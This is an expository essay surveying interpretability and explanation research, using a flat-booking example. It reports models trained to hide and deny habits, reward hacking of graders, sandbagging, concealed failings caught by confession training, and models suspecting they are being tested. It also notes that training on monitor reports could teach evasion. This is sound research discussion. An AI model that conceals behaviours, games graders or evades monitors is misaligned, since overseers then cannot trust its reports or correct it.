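The researchers tested the adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden habits that other researchers had trained them to deny. An automated investigator using the adapter identified the habit in 59% of its attempts, compared with 53% using the next-best tool. Each attempt allowed ten guesses and counted as a success if any of them was right, so a person relying on the adapter would still have to work out which guess to believe.

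The adapter also produced many false reports. When Shenoy and colleagues attached it to models without the habits it had been trained on, it tended to describe those habits anyway. In one test, two models that underperformed on purpose reported doing something like this in 33% of their answers with the adapter, but AuditBench models without this habit also reported it in 15.8% of theirs. The adapter had evidently picked up some information about the models, but also a tendency to repeat descriptions it had learned in training.

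Shenoy and colleagues think the models already contained most of the information and that the adapter helped them state it. A much smaller adapter, trained in a single layer of a 14-billion-parameter model, achieved 69% of the full adapter's performance, which supports this view. But they don't claim that the models introspect in the strict sense.

A list of habits can also leave out what connects them. Another research team had trained a model to exploit the biases of an automatic grader. With the adapter, the model reported 16 of 52 such habits, compared with two without it, but it never reported that it was trying to get a high score. A system might likewise report that it prefers short listings, central locations and the first option, but not that these preferences save it work. The client also couldn't tell from such a list which habit, if any, had determined the choice of Mill Lane.

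### Rewarding a confession

OpenAI has tried training a model to report where it fell short of its instructions. *Training LLMs for honesty via confessions* (Joglekar et al., 2025) calls this a "confession", a separate report that the model writes on request after its main answer. The report lists the instructions the model was supposed to follow, assesses whether it followed them, and mentions anything unclear. For the flats, it could reveal that the client asked for the better flat without defining "better", and that the model never looked up Station Road on a map. A confession therefore covers parts of an account that most research on explanation leaves out.

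A grader scores the confession only for honesty, and the score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer. A model that cut corners and still earned a high reward can therefore admit it without losing any of that reward. The researchers tried the method on a version of GPT-5 Thinking, with tests that included invented facts, broken instructions and attempts to cheat. When the main answer concealed a failing, the model often admitted it in the confession, and training modestly improved its honesty.

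Joglekar and colleagues state openly that the method assumes telling the truth is the easiest way for the model to earn the reward for a confession. A model could also earn it with a false report that the grader accepts. This is less likely if the grader can check the report against an action log, as it could for the missing map search. The grader can't easily check a claim about why the model preferred Mill Lane. And if a model hasn't detected that it misunderstood "better", its report can be completely honest without mentioning the mistake.

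### Training a separate role to answer questions

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* proposes training for accuracy on a wider range of questions than confessions cover. The researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a new role, the observer, alongside its usual role as the assistant. The observer uses the same parameters and can read the same activations, but answers questions about the assistant in the third person. The researchers thought this separation would help because they could train the observer only for accuracy, while the assistant also has to please its users.

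In one part of the training, the observer had to predict what the assistant would do with a request. In another, the researchers instructed the assistant to behave unusually, for example by talking like a pirate. The observer saw the reply but not the instruction, and had to answer questions about the behaviour.

The researchers then tested whether the observer could recognise five kinds of behaviour, including cheating on programming tasks and changing a moral judgement to please the user. Its score was the chance that it would rate a random case with the behaviour as more suspicious than a random case without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

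| Who answered the questions | Average score |
|---|---|
| The observer | 0.907 |
| The assistant, after the same training about itself | 0.877 |
| The assistant, after general honesty training | 0.864 |
| A different, more capable model reading the conversation | 0.828 |
| The original assistant | 0.776 |
| Two larger models given the observer's training data | 0.684 and 0.647 |

The two models in the last row learned from the same examples but didn't share the assistant's parameters, so the researchers take their low scores as evidence of privileged access. The comparison isn't conclusive, because both also did worse than the outside model that had received no such training. They may have been poor at the task or learned badly from data designed for another model. The researchers leave open whether the observer reads the assistant's internal states or has only learned to predict its behaviour.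 They suggest altering those states directly to find out, as Lindsey did with injected concepts.

Training the observer unexpectedly raised the assistant's own score when it was questioned directly. The score rose from 0.776 to 0.892, although the researchers had trained only the observer to answer questions about the assistant. The observer's skill may have carried over to the assistant, but the assistant's behaviour had also changed somewhat, which may have made it easier to judge.

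Every question in these tests had two possible answers, and the researchers didn't assess explanations the observer gave in its own words. An observer might therefore recognise that the assistant had changed its recommendation to please the client, yet still answer "Why Mill Lane?" poorly.

The researchers advise developers not to use the observer's reports to train the assistant, because the assistant might learn to evade the observer instead of behaving better. Grading a chain of thought carries the same risk.

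## Can a separate tool put a model's internal states into words?

Instead of relying on a model to explain itself, researchers can copy its activations while it chooses Mill Lane and interpret them with a separate tool. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) preferred this to asking Claude whether it had suspected a test, because a model asked that question can reread the whole conversation and notice clues it had missed earlier, and it may not answer honestly. A tool that receives only the activations from one moment has less chance to make new inferences, and may give an accurate report even if the model wouldn't.

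### Features and circuits

The older way of reading activations starts by looking for patterns in them that mean something. Researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a large dictionary of patterns and rebuilds each list of activations by adding a few of them together:

$$h \approx f_1d_1 + f_2d_2 + \dots + f_nd_n$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations, each $d$ is a pattern from the dictionary, and each $f$ is the strength of that pattern. Nearly all the strengths are zero. The patterns are features, like the ones Lindsey and colleagues traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59.

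Training produces the features but doesn't label them. To label a feature, a person or another model looks at the texts in which it is most active and notes what they have in common, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025), which uses a related method, lists snippets of text for one feature with a score for each. A question about how to write a piece of software scores 4.3, and "How do we promote your campaign?" scores 3.2. The feature is labeled as responding to the word "How".

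Language models now write many of these labels. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025), Llama 3.3 70B wrote each label from examples in which the feature was active to different degrees. The researchers then tested whether the label could distinguish new examples from similar texts in which the feature was inactive. A label that passes this test can still be inaccurate for other kinds of text. For example, a feature labelled "railway noise" from property listings might also respond to rail strikes.

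The other half of the method is to trace how features act on one another and draw the result as a diagram called an attribution graph. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used one to investigate a strange mistake. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and told it to use a calculation tool, which they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The graph contained an "ends in 91" feature, active while the model was still reading the question, and an "ends in 92" feature, active on the tool's result. Both influenced the answer, but the 91 feature had more influence. Apparently the model had worked out the sum before it used the tool, then relied on its own answer.

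That last sentence is an interpretation by people who can read the graph. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, says that sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs "don't speak for themselves". A graph for the flats might have arrows to "Mill Lane" from features for trains, home working, rent and the start of a list. The client would need a specialist to work out which of these was the answer to the question.

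### Giving the activations to another model

In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) trained a decoder, a language model that receives another model's activations as part of its input and answers questions about them in ordinary words. For the flats, the decoder might receive the activations from the moment the system wrote "Mill Lane", along with the question "What does the user care about most?" It would not see the request or the listings.

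The training set had 16,732 examples. In each one, a model held a conversation under an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and the researchers recorded its activations. They paired the activations with a question about the model's behaviour whose answer followed from the instruction. They masked the activations for the instruction itself, so the decoder couldn't simply read it and had to detect its effect on the rest of the conversation.

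The method was influential, but its results have not been easy to reproduce. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) reports a failed attempt to get the decoder working from the released code and trained model. The paper left the decoder out of its comparison because a broken one would have made the paper's own method look better than it was.

### Did the decoder need the activations?

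A decoder that outputs "peace and quiet" may have found that idea in the activations, or it may have recovered only the words "work from home" and "railway" and guessed the rest, as anyone would.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether decoders learn anything about a model beyond the text it has just read. They compared decoders with ordinary models given only the text, using questions from earlier decoder studies, such as which currency a country uses. With Llama's activations, a decoder trained by the LatentQA method scored 64% on average, the same as an ordinary copy of Llama given only the text. With the model Ministral, the ordinary copy scored 68% and the decoder 61%. The researchers also trained a model to reconstruct the original text from the activations. Answers based on this reconstruction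 were about as accurate as the decoder's on most of the tasks. These questions therefore couldn't show whether a decoder had learned anything beyond the text.

A better test needs facts that only the model under study has learned. The researchers invented people, gave each a country, a favourite food and other attributes, and trained a model on their biographies. They then gave the model text about a person and passed the model's activations to a decoder that had not been trained on the biographies. When people's countries fitted their names, the decoder identified the country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the attributes so that names were no longer a clue, its accuracy fell to 3%. With made-up names and made-up countries, its accuracy was zero.

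They also did the reverse, training the decoder, but not the model it was describing, on the facts. An accurate decoder should then have reported none of them, but this one gave the "right" answer 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible values. But the model under study had never encountered those values, so the answers must have come from the decoder.

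A decoder could easily do the same with the flats, giving quiet as the reason for the choice whatever the activations contained. Using its explanation instead of the system's own would then replace one model's confabulation with another's.

### Finding secrets that the text doesn't contain

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained decoders on about a million examples from a much wider range of material. They kept the questions about hidden instructions and added yes/no questions, such as whether a film review was positive. In a third exercise, the decoder had to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the ones whose activations it received. This exercise needs no human answers, so researchers can create as many examples as they like from ordinary text.

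An oracle, as the researchers call their decoder, reads a prompt in which question marks hold places for the activations. In an early layer, software adds the borrowed activations $v$ to the oracle's own activations $h$ at each of these places:

$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

The double bars stand for the overall size of a list of numbers. The formula scales the borrowed activations to the same size as the oracle's own, so that activations from different sources have a similar effect.

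Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that withheld information. Other researchers had trained 20 versions of Google's model Gemma to help a user guess a secret word without ever writing it. Another model, a version of Llama, followed coded instructions that it never revealed. Karvonen and colleagues also repeated the test with invented people whose attributes they had shuffled.

| What the oracle had to report | Oracle's accuracy | Comparison |
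|---|---|---|
| The secret word | 21% | 4% for the best earlier tool that used activations |
| The coded instruction | 59% | 52% for the best earlier tool that used activations |
| An invented person's attributes, open models | About 14% | About 5% without training |
| An invented person's attributes, Claude Haiku 3.5 | 35% | About the same with less varied training |

In these tests, the oracles recovered information that wasn't in the text, which the earlier decoders mostly failed to do. But their scores are low, and asking the model directly can work better. The open models that had learned about the invented people correctly answered more than 80% of open-ended questions about them. An oracle is most useful when a model hides something or can't report it.

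Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their oracles often guess wrongly and are not trained to express doubt, so they answer even when they have little evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built similar oracles for Opus 4.6. Asked to explain a reply about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle made up a story about memorable brand names. Rephrasing a question also shifted the oracles' scores by about ten percentage points. A developer who asks "Was it the railway?" gives the oracle a plausible answer to use when it lacks a better one.

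*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) identifies faults in two of the three kinds of training data and proposes partial fixes, including better conversations and activations from several layers at once. It reports that the oracles are still hard to evaluate, because an oracle may do well by reconstructing the surrounding text.

### Checking a description by rebuilding the activations

To train an oracle, researchers need questions with known answers, and nobody knows in advance why a system chose Mill Lane. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoid this problem with a natural language autoencoder, which consists of two language models. One receives a list of activations and describes it in a few short paragraphs. The other receives only the description and tries to rebuild the original numbers. Training rewards the first model for descriptions that lead to a close match, and trains the second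 to make better use of them. The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \lVert h - \hat{h}\rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

Here $h$ is the original list, $\hat{h}$ is the rebuilt one, and $\bar{h}$ is the average of many lists. A perfect copy scores 1, and always giving the average scores 0. The autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

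A description can score well without being true or even readable. In early attempts, some descriptions turned into gibberish while the score went up. The researchers therefore first trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking as it read a text. This kept the descriptions readable, but they say it also introduced biases they haven't studied carefully. To test whether the two models had developed a private code, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

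The most useful result for someone making a request came from early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, the user mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. Descriptions of the model's activations referred to Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". It seemed to treat the user as a Russian speaker writing in English. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which the messages had been translated into English but the replies had not. The tool revealed how the model represented the user, which the researchers probably would not have thought to ask an oracle about.

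For the rigged sum, the descriptions suggested the same explanation as the attribution graph. They also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the conflict at that point and had not planned to deceive. This is a reasonable interpretation, but someone who read only that description might have accused the model of lying.

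### True themes and false details

The descriptions often contain false claims. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about specific details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it also appeared in the descriptions of nearby tokens. Deleting a true claim usually made the rebuilt activations less accurate than deleting a false one did, but this difference was not reliable enough to check whether an individual claim was true.

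They could measure these errors only for claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. A claim about what the model was thinking is much harder to check. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* avoids calling a description false for mentioning dogs when the text is a baking recipe, because the model might have been computing something about dogs, however unlikely that is.

A good score for rebuilding activations doesn't show that a description is accurate either. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses an experiment by Slava Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method. His descriptions were specific enough to pick out the right activations from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. But simple formulas trained to detect particular properties classified the same activations better than the descriptions did. Chalnev took his result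 as a sign that the procedure worked, "not that the descriptions are good". A phone number identifies a person without describing them. Similarly, a description could contain enough clues to rebuild the activations but be wrong about what they mean.

Researchers therefore look for evidence from outside the autoencoder:

- **Other activations.** *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026), which ranks candidate phrases by how well they match a model's activations, keeps the candidates the same and swaps in activations from elsewhere. If the ranking doesn't change, it can't have depended on the activations.
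- **Unspoken facts.** *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses facts that help a model predict the next word but that it probably hasn't learned to mention, such as a blogger's age or an essay writer's native language. The researchers also ask the model directly, in 32 different ways, to check that the information really is hidden.
- **Edited descriptions.** Fraser-Taliente and colleagues change a description, rebuild the activations from both versions, and add the difference to the running model. If the description captured something that matters, the model's behaviour should change to fit the edit.

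They tried the last of these on the couplet about the rabbit. When they replaced the rabbit with a mouse in the description, Opus 4.6 ended the poem with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. That might have happened just because the edit contained those words. In a stricter test, the model had to give an odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. It usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, the model gave odd numbers more often, though the edit contained no instruction to do so. This is good evidence that the description had captured something the model was using. But the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers had trouble reproducing it through the public version of the model.

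The researchers also tested whether the descriptions could show when a model suspected it was being tested. In ten of 16 evaluations, the descriptions mentioned this suspicion in more than 5% of conversations, and in seven of those ten the model never wrote about it. Making the test questions more realistic tended to lower the rate. In ordinary coding conversations the rate was 4% (two of 50), and both conversations were about designing evaluations. The rate seems to rise and fall with the model's suspicion, but the researchers warn that a rate of 20% doesn't mean the model was 20% sure.

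### Which states can a model put into words?

Even an accurate translator might miss some of what goes on inside a model. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, investigated which internal states a model can report, mostly using Claude Sonnet 4.5. They measured how a small change to the activations at one layer affects what the model is likely to write, either immediately or later on, and averaged the effect over 1,000 texts:

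$$J_\ell = \text{average of } \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}$$

The fraction is the rate at which the last layer's activations at token $t'$ change when layer $\ell$'s activations change at token $t$, where $t$ is either $t'$ or an earlier token. From this average, the researchers calculated a pattern for each token in the model's vocabulary. If the pattern for "orange" is strong, the model is ready to mention oranges if they become relevant. When the researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" ranked first, though it didn't appear in the output.

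Only a few of these patterns are strongly active at any moment. The J-space is the set of all activations formed by adding together a small number of these patterns, usually no more than 25. It accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activations.

To test whether this small share was responsible for what the model reported, the researchers asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. They split the activation pattern for a different sport into the part inside the J-space and the part outside it, scaled both parts to the same strength, and used each separately to replace the model's choice. The new sport reached the model's top five answers in 59% of trials with the inside part but only 5% with the outside part, although the outside part had made up about 93% of the original pattern. When the researchers also prevented the concept from re-entering the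 J-space in later layers, the effect of the outside part disappeared.

This result follows partly from the method, since the researchers defined the J-space by its effect on words. But it suggests that a model can represent a great deal that it isn't ready to report. Anthropic notes that when researchers blocked the J-space, the model could still speak fluently, use correct grammar and recall simple facts, but could no longer do more complex reasoning. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) compare these findings with their theory of how information becomes conscious in the brain. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences, and the client's question doesn't depend on the answer.

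Another of their experiments is more relevant to the flats. The model read a passage about past events and had to predict the next word. It chose a suitable word, so it must have used the tense, but "past" never appeared among its strongest patterns. When the researchers instead asked when the events took place, "past" did appear while the model read the same passage. Similarly, a client's question, "Did the noise matter?", might bring "noise" into the J-space, even if it wasn't there when the system made its choice.

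The method covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it could miss "close to the railway" as a whole, and the researchers describe it as approximate and incomplete. Other methods may still be able to read a state outside the J-space. For example, a specialist can label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it, whether or not the model could ever mention it. It is less certain that natural language autoencoders can describe such states, because both of their models begin as copies of the model under study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that the copies may be unable to describe whatever the original can't put into words.

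### What a translator could add to "because it's quieter"

Suppose the system has booked Mill Lane and explained that it is quieter. A developer could run a natural language autoencoder on the activations at the word "better" in the client's request. If the descriptions of several nearby tokens all mentioned low prices, the system had probably taken "better" to mean "cheaper", much as Opus 4.6 took its user for a Russian speaker. The system's own explanation might not reveal this, especially if the system had not detected the ambiguity.

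The developer could also examine the activations at the end of Mill Lane's listing, before the system had read about Station Road. Attention only covers earlier text, so these activations can't contain anything about the railway. If the translator's descriptions of them already referred to a settled choice, the railway probably didn't decide it. If the descriptions mentioned the railway, the translator must have introduced that detail. The system can't offer this kind of evidence when the client asks "Why Mill Lane?", because by then its context includes both listings and its own decision.

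A description would only give the developer something to test. The developer would then swap the order of the listings or delete the railway, and rerun the request to see whether the choice changed. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also explores putting the difference between two sets of activations into words, which might show what else changed inside the system when the railway was deleted.

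All this takes a lot of computation and requires access to the activations, which a client using a chatbot doesn't have. The autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for every token it describes, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token in a conversation longer than about 10,000 tokens. But if reordering the listings did change the choice, the developer could tell the client something the system had not: "It had settled on Mill Lane before it read about Station Road, and when we put Station Road first, it chose that instead."

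## Do explanations help the people who receive them?

An explanation can make the client feel informed, help them predict what the system will do next time, or help them make a better decision. It may do one of these without the others. Suppose Mill Lane is above a pub, which the listing mentions only in its last line. A client who is told only "I've booked Mill Lane" might read the listing before Thursday and cancel. If the message adds "because it's quieter, and you work from home", the client feels better informed, sees no need to read the listing, and wastes an evening.

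Ratings like those people gave the Frogger sentences mainly measure the feeling. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured decisions as well. In the study, 27 people did puzzles that asked for the missing piece of a visual pattern. They answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing an AI system's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation, which was either a written argument or a heat map. Seeing the system's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. Seeing the explanation raised their average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5, but accuracy stayed about the same, at 48.8%.

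A text can also make people feel they understand a process it had no part in. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed people a reasoning model's answers to hard science and mathematics problems. Some participants also saw the model's chain of thought, while others saw an argument for the answer, written afterwards by a different model. Participants found the argument helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the chain of thought.

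### Describing a system and predicting it

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019), 124 people with no training in AI watched a program play a simple strategy game. For each of 14 decisions, the program attacked one of four objects. Participants predicted its choice, then saw what it did. One group also saw bars showing how many points the program expected to gain or lose from each attack, divided into types such as damage to friendly forts. Another group saw heat maps of what had influenced those estimates, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. The bars explained the program's choices faithfully, because it always chose the attack with the highest total expected score.

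Afterwards, participants described how the program made its decisions. The group that had seen both explanations gave significantly better descriptions than the group that had seen neither. Eight people noticed that the program was too cautious about harming its own side, and all eight had seen the bars.

Better descriptions didn't reliably lead to better predictions. At three of the 14 points, the group with both explanations predicted worst and the group with neither predicted best. At one of these, the program attacked the weakest enemy, but some people with both explanations tried to take account of everything they had seen. That group also ran out of time 17 times, compared with ten for the other three groups combined. At other points the explanations seemed to help, and different situations called for different kinds of explanation. As in the ALMANACS test, the explanations concerned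 earlier decisions, not the one being predicted.

### Deciding with a system that is sometimes wrong

By 2020, several studies had found that people made better decisions when an AI system explained its recommendations. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that in these studies the system did better alone than with a person. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the system's help, but the system alone was right 87% of the time. The explanations might have helped only by persuading people to defer to the system.

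Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the system were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. People working with the system did better than either people or the system alone. But explanations brought no significant improvement over showing how confident the system was. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's recommendations, which often helped when the system was right and hurt when it was wrong.

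*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern with text from language models. The researchers asked 308 people eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Most people in a pilot study had got these questions wrong. A fictional system called Theta gave an answer to each question, which was right half the time, and sometimes added an explanation, links to sources, or both.

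| What people saw besides Theta's answer | People's accuracy when Theta was right | People's accuracy when Theta was wrong | Confidence when Theta was wrong (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 4.92 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 5.47 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 5.43 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% | 5.61 |

When Theta was wrong, an explanation made people more confident and slightly less accurate. Whether explanations help overall depends on how often the system is right:

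$$\text{overall accuracy} = p\,r + (1-p)\,w$$

Here $p$ is the share of the system's answers that are right, $r$ is people's accuracy on those questions, and $w$ is their accuracy on the rest. With Theta right half the time, explanations alone raised overall accuracy from 44.5% to 47.7%, while sources alone raised it to 52.6%. If the figures in the table also held for a system that was right 90% of the time, explanations would raise accuracy from 62.7% to 72.1%, and sources to only 69.2%. But anyone who copied that system's answers would score 90%. Explanations would help mainly by getting people to copy more often, and would not help them catch the system's mistakes.

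More persuasive wording doesn't seem to make explanations more helpful. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted whether a student would pass a class or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and most also saw an explanation in neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive language. People followed the prediction more often with a neutral explanation than without one, but none of the explanations significantly changed their accuracy. An exploratory analysis suggests that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions, even though participants found out after each decision whether they had been right.

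Cohen and colleagues found an exception, in which explanations did help people tell right answers from wrong ones. They gave 80 people LSAT questions with answers from ChatGPT-5, choosing the questions so that six of its ten answers were right. People who saw only the answers scored 48.5%, while those who also saw the model's explanations scored 72.5%, above the model's own 60%. Explanations raised the share of the model's mistakes that people corrected from 27.5% to 47.5%, which is still less than half.

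This is probably because an LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to check an argument about it. A written argument about a visual pattern is harder to check, and readers can't check a claim about Brazil's population without looking it up. The quality of the explanation may matter too. Cohen and colleagues also tested expert-written explanations from Bansal and colleagues' experiment, and people who saw those scored only 55.5%. Each group had only 20 people, so the result needs repeating, but it shows that explanations don't necessarily mislead.

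### Why fluent wording raises trust

A sign of quality helps people choose between answers only if it is more common with right answers than with wrong ones. Fluency doesn't help, because a language model can write equally well in support of either. When Theta gave an explanation without sources, people rated its justification 5.52 out of 7 if the answer was right and 5.51 if it was wrong. Chen and colleagues similarly found almost no correlation between plausibility and precision.

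Kim and colleagues argue that people with little time or knowledge fall back on superficial signs such as fluency, and that this problem gets worse when the system has more knowledge than they do. The mere presence of an explanation can also persuade people. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (Weld and Bansal, 2018) cites a finding by the psychologist Derek Koehler that people think a claim is more likely to be true once someone has presented an explanation for it.

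Human-like wording also confuses people about how a system reached its answer. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. Many took its replies as at least partly faithful accounts of how it had reached its answers, especially when the replies went step by step or cited sources. But these replies were justifications, which need not be faithful to that process. Three participants who knew a lot about language models rejected the idea that ChatGPT could explain how it reached an answer.

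### What has reduced the effect

The evidence of a benefit is strongest for sources. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, providing sources raised people's accuracy both when Theta was right and when it was wrong, but 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open any. The people who clicked may have been more careful anyway. The sources were also real and mostly accurate, and invented ones could make a wrong answer look more trustworthy.

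*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared ways of helping people check AI-generated answers against a document. People who saw relevant passages from the document judged the answers about as well as people who had the whole text, and faster. People who saw a language model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer were also quick, but they relied on the AI too much and were less accurate. For the flats, this suggests showing the client the line about the railway instead of only a sentence describing that line.

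People were also less likely to agree with a wrong answer when its explanation visibly contradicted itself. They agreed 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% when the explanation didn't contradict itself. One contradictory explanation included the claim that more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but its figures were 213 million out of 430 million, about half. Only three of the 12 explanations Kim and colleagues used for wrong answers contradicted themselves, so some of the difference may come from the questions. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could highlight contradictions, but this would miss wrong explanations that are consistent.

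Palod and colleagues gave people arguments both for and against the answer. Participants then accepted 46.9% of wrong answers, compared with 54.2% when they saw no explanation and 58.0% when they saw only an argument in favour. This result is promising but uncertain, because each figure comes from only about 100 judgements by 25 people. They claim that two-sided arguments were the only format that improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but their figures also show a smaller improvement with chain-of-thought summaries.

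The evidence is mixed on whether showing people a system's uncertainty helps them. In a second puzzle experiment, Cohen and colleagues showed some people the probability the system gave to each possible answer. These people corrected 37.5% of its mistakes, while people who saw written explanations corrected 16.2%, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. On the LSAT questions, people who saw probabilities did no better overall than people who saw only the answer. Microsoft advises designers to communicate uncertainty instead of giving an explanation when the system's confidence is low. That is sensible, provided the system's confidence reliably indicates whether it is right.

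### Letting people ask more

Weld and Bansal argue that explanations should be interactive. Since a simple explanation of a complex system may hide something important, they would let users "drill down until they are satisfied with their understanding".

A conversation also lets users say which alternative answer they have in mind. In Weld and Bansal's example, a program identifies a picture as an indigo bunting, a small blue bird, and cites the colour as its reason. A user who wonders why it didn't choose denim trousers can say so, and the program can cite the wings and beak instead.

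This is a good argument for interaction, but people's satisfaction is a poor guide to when they should stop asking questions. When Theta was right and gave no sources, an explanation cut the share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 71.4% to 28.2%. When it was wrong, the share fell almost as much, from 65.3% to 27.6%. A fluent explanation can therefore lead people to stop asking questions before they discover a mistake.

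Asking more questions didn't clearly help in the small study with ChatGPT either. Kim and colleagues had the 16 participants repeat their tasks using follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT to explain why it might be wrong. In 44 of 47 cases, people gave the same final answer as before. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight. Weld and Bansal wanted the explanation to be a simplified model of the system, adjusted to the user's questions. A language model can answer every follow-up without using such a model, so more conversation may only produce more text that sounds plausible. Follow-up questions are more useful when they lead to something outside the conversation, such as a source or a new test.

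### What a client can check

As with the human assistant's report, the client can check some parts of a system's account more easily than others.

| Part of the account | Example | What the client can check |
|---|---|---|
| How the system understood the request | "I took 'better' to mean better to live in" | Whether this is what they meant |
| What it did | "I booked Thursday at six" | Whether the letting agent or the action log confirms it |
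| What it left out | "I don't know the heating costs" | Whether the listings give them, but not whether there are other gaps, without redoing some of the work |
| Why it made the choice | "Because it's quieter" | Whether Mill Lane is quieter, but not whether this decided the choice |

As the last row shows, a link to Station Road's listing can prove that the flat backs on to a railway, but not that the railway influenced the system. Most of the experiments on decisions tested whether people could judge an answer, so even a format that did well in them might not help the client find out why the system gave that answer.

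### Designing an account that people can test

The system should restate the request before it acts, because the client is the best judge of what they meant and can easily correct a mistake at that stage. It might say "I'll look for the flat that's better to live in, since you work from home, and book an evening viewing." If the client wanted the cheaper flat, they can say so before it books anything. None of the experiments above tested this, so those two reasons are the only support for it here. The restatement should be short and cover only the choices that would change the result, because too much detail could overwhelm the client, as it did some of the people watching the strategy game.

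The system should also give reasons that help people predict what it would do. Weld and Bansal suggest that a system is intelligible to the extent that a user can predict how changing one feature would change its output. "Because it's quieter" gives the client only a rough idea of this. "Station Road is £60 cheaper, and I'd have picked it if it didn't back on to the railway" is much better, because it includes the main argument for Station Road and the change that would have reversed the choice.

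Software could then offer the client a counterfactual test, rerunning the request several times without the railway. It should do this in a new conversation, since a model given its earlier explanation may stay consistent with it. The software should also test whether the order of the listings mattered, since few clients would think to ask.

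## How much depends on the state of the art when the system is built?

A machine's ability to explain how it handled a request depends much more on when it was built than a person's ability depends on the era. A human assistant in 1970 could have explained the booking at Mill Lane about as well as one could today. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described two obstacles for machines in *Human arguments and AI control*, an essay from before language models could hold a conversation. A system that communicates badly will struggle to explain its reasoning to anybody, as a four-year-old does. A system far more sophisticated than its user will also struggle, as a brilliant expert does with a layperson.

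Language models have mostly removed the first obstacle. SHRDLU and MYCIN could discuss only what somebody had written down for them, but a current model can discuss almost any request. However, a four-year-old who can't explain a decision may lack both the words and knowledge of the cause, and language models have gained the words much faster than the self-knowledge. The second obstacle grows as models take on problems that their users couldn't solve. It hardly matters in the example of the flats, since any client can follow an argument about trains. It would matter more if the client asked the system to compare two forty-page leases.

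### A test with human experts

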